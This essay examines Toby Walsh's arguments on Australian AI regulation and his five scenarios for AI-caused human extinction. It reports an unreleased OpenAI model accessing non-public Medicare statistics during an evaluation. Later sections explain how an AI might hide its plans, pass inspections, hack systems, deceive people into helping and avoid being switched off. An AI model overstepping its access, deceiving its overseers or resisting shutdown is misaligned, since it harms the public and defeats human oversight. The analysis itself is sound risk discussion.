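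Another article in The Conversation that month pointed out, as Walsh had not, that the government wanted to concentrate on "high-risk" AI without having settled what that meant or who would decide. Risk depends on where and how people use a tool. Knitting needles, for example, are harmless at home, but airport security treats them as dangerous. A law limited to policing and hiring would not protect a teenager confiding in a general-purpose chatbot. The article also recommended a permanent advisory body, because a temporary one could not deal with uses of AI that nobody had thought of yet.

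### The comparison with Britain

In both articles, Walsh complained about funding as much as law. He called missing out on AI the biggest risk of all, and in 2024 he compared Australia's investment with Britain's. The British government had announced another £1 billion (A$1.9 billion) for AI, on top of more than £1 billion earlier, while Australia had announced less than A$200 million. Walsh wrote that Australia's investment was "20 times smaller", although its economy and population were around a third of Britain's.

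The total comes out about right:

- Britain: A$1.9 billion + A$1.9 billion = A$3.8 billion
- Australia: A$0.2 billion
- Ratio: 3.8 ÷ 0.2 = 19

But a country with a third of the economy would need to spend only a third as much to make the same effort, which reduces the gap from 19 times to about six. Walsh mentioned the difference in size but did not adjust for it, so readers are likely to remember the larger number.

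Walsh was also wrong to put Australia's economy at a third the size of Britain's. It was about half the size in 2023, which puts the gap nearer ten times and strengthens his argument. His other figures are less certain. He put Britain's commitment at just over £1 billion, but in the 2023 article he had said it was already "several billion" pounds. Both articles also count announcements, which governments can withdraw. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it revived the following year. Australia was probably well behind, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

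The same article says AI may increase Australia's economy by 40% by 2030, adding A$600 billion a year. These figures are inconsistent, because Australia's annual output was then about A$2.6 trillion, and A$600 billion is less than a quarter of that.

At the Press Club he made new comparisons, saying that over five years Canada had invested about six times as much in AI as Australia, and Singapore fifteen times as much. Per person, Canada invested about four times as much as Australia and Singapore more than sixty times as much. He also wanted Australia to double its spending on research and development from 1.68% of GDP, to bring it into line with other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD average is about 2.7%, so doubling would take Australia well above it.

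Walsh has an interest in this, since his field would receive some of the money, but that doesn't make him wrong. Others agree that Australia should build its own AI. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reports that local companies and AI experts urged a Senate committee to favour Australian suppliers, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements.

### The government drops its guardrails

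For a while the government moved towards Walsh's position. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails. Companies that built or used high-risk AI would have to test it, ensure a person could intervene, and let people challenge decisions it made about them. The proposal also covered the most capable general-purpose models, which partly answered the objection about chatbots. Husic also promised a permanent advisory body.

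Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election, and the government dropped both plans. In August it quietly scrapped the advisory body, after spending $188,000 to choose 12 nominees from 275 applicants. In November it announced an AI Safety Institute, and in December it published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead of the guardrails. The institute, with $30 million in funding, would sit inside the industry department. It would test AI and advise on gaps in the law, but would have no power to penalise companies.

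Walsh had welcomed the institute, but in his Press Club address on 25 February 2026 he attacked the rest of the government's approach. He had served on the temporary expert group and said the government had ignored "almost all" of the advice he gave it, including his call for a dedicated AI law. He asked what made Australia so special that it could enjoy the benefits of AI without the kinds of laws other nations were introducing. He also asked why ministers would refuse free, private advice from independent experts, and promised that he and his colleagues would now give it in public.

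The minister's spokesperson answered that the institute could find gaps in regulation "if and as they emerge", so the government would not have to rely "solely" on outsiders. That is a good reason to have an institute but not to abolish the advisory body. A government can have both, and departmental staff work for the minister whose policy they are assessing.

The government has a better argument for going slowly. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said that Australia could lose investment altogether if it tried to legislate for every possible risk, and that it needed the flexibility to keep pace with change and learn from other countries. Australia is a small market for AI, and companies can build their data centres elsewhere.

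Walsh's question about other nations was also selective. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, note that neither the United States nor Britain has a comprehensive AI law, and that the EU is struggling to put its rules on high-risk AI into practice. But the two legal scholars don't defend the government. They argue that existing law copes badly with partly autonomous systems whose decisions are hard to explain, because it is hard to establish who is responsible for the harm. Courts had heard almost no test cases, and at least 21 policies covered the use of AI in government alone. They also think the lack of clear rules creates the uncertainty that companies dislike. This answers the worry about investment more usefully than anything in Walsh's speech, because it accepts that investment matters.

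Walsh's best example of a harm that needed a new law was deepfake nudes, because parliament had to make distributing them a crime. But that law was narrow, as was the one barring children under 16 from social media. His example supports passing new laws where old ones fail, which is close to the government's stated policy, more than it supports a general AI law.

Walsh and the government always held similar views on copyright. Walsh described using books, including his own, to train AI without consent as theft. The government had already rejected a copyright exemption for AI companies in 2025, and in July 2026 Albanese also used the word "theft".

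In that July speech Albanese also promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his own department. The standards mainly covered data centres and artists' rights. Companies would have to pay for new power supplies and use less water. Matulionyte thought this was a good start but wanted much more done about misinformation, deepfakes and unsafe health apps.

### The OpenAI breach and the committee

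On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during an evaluation got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September. It sent the notice to a general inbox that staff check once a day. OpenAI said the model had not seen anyone's personal health records.

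Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, at the Opposition's suggestion and before the breach became public. On 6 October the committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised. Walsh wrote in The Guardian the next day that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at him.

The members were tougher than that suggests. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, calls the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon agrees that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, a damaging admission for both the company and the government. But Walsh had a point about questions like the one from Andrew Hastie, the Opposition's deputy leader in the lower house, who invited Kwon to give a 60-second "elevator pitch" on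 the benefits of AI. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change.

When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied the tough questions himself. Brookes describes the exchange as bickering. Duniam's complaint was reasonable if he wanted better hearings, because an expert's questions are most useful before a witness appears. But choosing questions is the members' job, and Walsh had said in February that he would give his advice publicly and that politicians would find it uncomfortable.

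On 10 November the government returned to binding rules for AI developers when Albanese announced a regulator and a law covering every frontier AI company operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and tell the government quickly about incidents. Those that don't comply will face significant penalties. The government still has to pass the law.

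Walsh had said in February that regulating AI would be "a real vote winner". In an August poll that Pearlman cites, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. But it took a break-in at Medicare to change the policy. The companies did not resist much. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the committee they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

The new rules are also narrower than the guardrails Husic proposed. They apply to the companies that build the most capable models, not to an employer or police force that uses AI to make decisions about people. They would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach promptly, but they may do little about the harm that angered Walsh most unless the regulator counts a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal teenager as an incident.

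## Could AI kill everyone? Walsh's five scenarios

Most of the harms Walsh describes in his articles on chatbots affect one person at a time, such as a lonely teenager or a scam victim. In his September 2026 article *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, he considers the possibility that AI could kill everyone.

### Two statements from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from huge amounts of data. *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces the post on X in which Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew 167 million views. Walsh quoted another line, Coxon's claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before 2030.

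Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that several AI executives intensified the debate further by endorsing slower development.

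Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and other people's vary widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%. He has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Forecasters often give 0 to 10% by 2100, according to an article in Scientific American by a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute. Those forecasters gave lower numbers than Hubinger even though they allowed AI several more decades, so different deadlines don't explain the gap.

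We have no past extinctions by AI to check these claims against, so it makes sense to ask, as Walsh does, how AI would kill everyone. Some people who take the risk seriously also want more detail. *On thinking about AI risks concretely*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the dominant account because it "is averse to discussing specific scenarios".

### The ranking

Walsh's text, which the Australian Human Rights Institute reprinted, orders the scenarios roughly from the vaguest to the most precise. He argues that this is also the order from least to most probable:

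1. A superintelligence kills us by a method we cannot foresee.
2. A superintelligence turns everything, including us, into paperclips.
3. An AI designs and releases a deadly virus.
4. An AI sets off a nuclear war.
5. AI damages societies until they break down.

Adding detail to a scenario normally makes it less probable. If A is "AI kills everyone" and B is "it uses a virus", then P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every case where AI kills everyone with a virus is also a case where AI kills everyone. Walsh can avoid this problem if his first scenario covers only methods that nobody has thought of, which excludes viruses and missiles. But then we can't judge how probable a scenario is from how vague it is, and he needs evidence about each one.

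The paperclip story is about why an AI might kill people, while the virus and the nuclear war are ways it could do so. An AI as indifferent to us as the paperclip maker could use either.

### A method nobody can foresee

Walsh finds this scenario annoying because it is so hard to argue with. We would have to be superintelligent to know what a superintelligence could do, so no one can win the argument by asking for details. He says that asking us to imagine what it could do is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war.

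A Gizmodo article gives the usual answer, that someone can predict how a process will end without predicting any of the steps. For example, a beginner playing a good chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing.

This is a fair reply, but it works for chess because both sides start with the same pieces. If the program starts with only a king and pawns, a decent club player will beat it. Humans start with the power stations, the armies and the off switch. The real disagreement is whether superior intelligence could overcome that handicap, which can't be settled by analogies to dogs or chess programs.

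### How far away is superintelligence?

Walsh's other reassurance is that superintelligence is "perhaps some distance away". He doesn't say how far, so the claim is almost as hard to test as the one he criticises. He also admits that readers might be less optimistic because AI had recently solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics and was apparently closing in on others.

Forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive vary widely. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took twenty years. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks we are "many, many key technical innovations away". In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still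 Cause Harm* (2026), he dismisses AI companies' hope that their models will program better versions of themselves as an idea that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The idea's age is a weak objection, because many computers can now write useful programs, which none could do in the 1960s.

Walsh had attacked the same idea ten years earlier, in his paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). The singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they leave humans far behind. He gave six reasons to doubt it:

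- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess.
- Human intelligence is nothing special, so reaching it need not set off a runaway process.
- Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it.
- Each improvement may be harder to find than the last.
- Intelligence may have limits, as speed does in physics.
- Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that even much faster machines make little headway.

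The point about diminishing returns is the most important, because the size of the gains determines how far self-improvement can go. If a machine's first improvement adds half its original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 1, so the machine never exceeds double its original ability. But if every generation is 10% better than the last, the machine is about 117 times better after fifty generations. Only experience with real systems can show which pattern they follow more closely.

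Some of the paper's other arguments have held up better than others. The difference between doing a task and getting better at it matters less once companies use their models to help build the next ones. The limits on computation still exist, but an AI could be dangerous without solving very hard problems perfectly. If human intelligence is nothing special, there is no particular reason for machines to stop at that level either.

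More importantly, Walsh was arguing only against a runaway process, and machines could surpass us without one. His 2018 book *2062* is named for the year by which the experts he surveyed expected machines to match human intelligence. If machines passed that point slowly, people would have more time to prepare, but the machines would still end up more intelligent than us.

An AI that was brilliant at hacking, persuasion and engineering could do enormous harm even if it was bad at other things, such as writing poetry.

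### Paperclips and planning permission

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. It does this without hating anybody, because its designers gave it a goal that left out everything else they cared about.

Walsh's answer has changed. In his February 2025 essay, he expected intelligence to bring wisdom and humility. In September 2026, he accepts that a superintelligence might be extraordinarily good at achieving its goals and indifferent to our survival, but he objects that the story of an AI covering the planet with paperclip factories "confuses intelligence with power". The AI would need planning permission, he argues, and even if it got it, there would be a public outcry, interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers.

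Intelligence and power are certainly different things, as any clever person with a stupid boss knows. But Walsh's obstacles only stop someone who announces a plan and waits for a reply. He links to a page on the part of the argument that deals with this, called instrumental convergence, but doesn't explain it. It goes like this:

1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computers and influence, and much harder to achieve after being switched off.
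2. A system that plans well enough will work this out, whatever its goal is.
3. It will also work out that people would switch it off if they knew what it was going to do.

The AI therefore has a reason to hide its plan to pave the planet until nobody can stop it. In the meantime, it would run one factory and pass every inspection.

While it waited, it could gain power in ways that need no planning permission, such as breaking into computers. The OpenAI model that got into Medicare's statistics wasn't a superintelligence and gained no power over anyone, but it did get past a barrier in pursuit of a dull goal. Until OpenAI admitted it, nobody in Australia knew there was anything to take to court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI could potentially take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Franzen.

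An AI could also act through people. If it had money, it could hire staff who didn't know they were working for an AI, and they could sign the planning application. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire with a few hundred Spaniards because tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought alongside him. Walsh himself has described chatbots that persuade their users of wild theories, and those chatbots weren't even following a plan.

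Another reason courts are a weak defence is that laws work only while someone is able and willing to enforce them. Killing chimpanzees is illegal, but they are still endangered, largely because people want to use their forest for other things.

Walsh's argument would be better if it were based on AI's physical dependence on people instead of on paperwork. AI needs people to make its chips, supply its electricity and carry out repairs. If it killed everyone before robots could do that work, it would soon stop running. Building those robots would take time and a lot of visible industry, so people would have a chance to notice. But they might welcome the robot factories, because they would look like economic growth.

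People may give AI power themselves. Companies give it access to email, bank accounts and code because that makes it more useful. In 2025 Walsh called it irresponsible to give AI control of critical infrastructure. Intelligence alone doesn't give AI power, so people have a good reason to follow his advice, but they may still ignore it.

### An engineered pandemic

According to the Free Press Journal, Walsh thinks a more concrete danger is that an AI might design and release a biological weapon. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a forecast by the research group AI Futures Project, AI kills humanity this way, but only after robots can keep the economy going.

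His evidence is a Stanford experiment in which researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory made for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. According to the newspaper, he dated the experiment to August 2026, but it appears to be work that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute first released in September 2025. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. The experiment shows that AI can help design a working virus, but that is far from an AI making a human disease by itself, let alone one that kills everybody.

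Walsh is doubtful because highly transmissible viruses tend to be less deadly. A virus that kills too quickly has less chance to spread. He adds that COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, and that modern medicine and sanitation would make the Black Death far less devastating today.

This is only a tendency. Smallpox spread well for centuries and killed around three in ten of those who caught it. Natural epidemics also aren't designed to kill everyone, but a deliberate one might be, so past epidemics can't set a firm upper limit on its death toll. They do suggest that killing everyone is very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

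With a human attacker, the AI would also not need power of its own, because a person can do the physical work and supply the laboratory. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Walsh's version involves losing control, but governments have reason to worry about AI as a weapon much sooner. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not be extinction, but it would kill more people than any previous disaster.

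### Nuclear war

In this scenario, the AI gets into nuclear command systems and starts a war, or produces false intelligence that pushes armed forces into a catastrophic decision. Walsh points out that human and technical errors have nearly caused nuclear war several times. Militaries are supposed to keep nuclear networks completely separate from the internet, but he doesn't think that makes them safe. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, got into an isolated Iranian facility on a USB drive and disabled centrifuges.

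This comes close to conceding the argument about paperclips. Stuxnet was software that destroyed guarded machinery without anyone's permission, and it relied on a person to carry it inside. If an AI could do something similar to a nuclear command system, its intelligence would have given it a great deal of power. In an AFP report, Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), a computer science professor makes the same point, saying that an AI could hack early warning systems and so "convince people to initiate nuclear war". The AI would not need to control any missiles, because the people who control them would fire them.

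Walsh could reply that destroying things is easier than building them. One convincing lie might start a war, but turning the planet into paperclips would take years of construction. This difference makes the paperclip story less likely as told, but it offers little reassurance about extinction, which requires only destruction.

In a near miss in 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. Human judgement worked in this case, but the false alarm came from a malfunctioning satellite. An intelligent forger trying to fool him would have known to show more than five missiles.

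None of this requires superintelligence. A mediocre system used in the wrong place might be enough, as with the "stupid AI" that Walsh fears in weapons.

### A breakdown of our own making

In the scenario Walsh ranks as most probable, AI harms society without killing people directly. *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), the French version of his article, suggests that the most credible danger may lie in the unemployment, disinformation and division AI causes. This fits his complaints about companies that profit from keeping people hooked.

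These effects are far easier to believe than the paperclip scenario, and some have begun. But they don't fit the ranking. "Society breaks down" is much vaguer than a worm on a USB drive, so the list doesn't run from vague to precise. It is also hard to see how unemployment and disinformation would kill *everyone*, since civil wars and collapsing states have killed millions of people but left many more alive. Walsh seems to have moved from asking which cause of extinction is most probable to asking which harm is most probable.

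Breakdown might still make the other scenarios worse. A divided country would handle a pandemic badly, and a government that couldn't tell real intelligence from fake would be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. On that reading, breakdown is better seen as a reason we might fail to prevent the third or fourth scenario than as a separate way everyone could die.

Franzen reaches a similar position for a different reason. He worries less about AI killing humanity than about some people using AI to oppress and kill others. Unlike Walsh's scenario, this requires somebody to intend the harm.

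### RAND and the five experts

The RAND study examines Walsh's question more thoroughly. Michael Vermeer, a scientist, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and described it in Scientific American. The three started out sceptical. They set aside whether AI would try to kill us and asked only whether it could kill every human being.

They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, they thought some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous, widespread and adaptable. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease, though isolated communities would be a serious obstacle. They worried about an AI deliberately heating the planet, a scenario Walsh doesn't include, because survivors would have nowhere to go. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not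 impossible.

They think an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and a way to keep running without us. This explains the gap between intelligence and power much better than the planning permission example does, because it includes deception. The first condition is the weak point, because Bostrom's argument is that an AI could kill us while aiming at something else.

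The answer also depends on what counts as killing everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "almost all" humans. A nuclear war that left a few million people alive would meet that definition but not RAND's.

In October 2025 The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. It introduced their answers with Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades. Walsh's doubts put his view closer to that of the three than to Hinton's. But editors chose the five, and the majority would have said yes if one of the three had answered differently, so the result is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

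Jacob Tsimerman, one of the two authors of the taxonomy, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, had always worried more about climate change, and he joined because he didn't know how worried he should be about AI. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average (0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million). Nobody has shown that they can, and even a small made-up percentage of eight billion is a large number. But Walsh's ranking doesn't refute this argument, because even the least likely of his five scenarios could be likely enough to be worth preventing.
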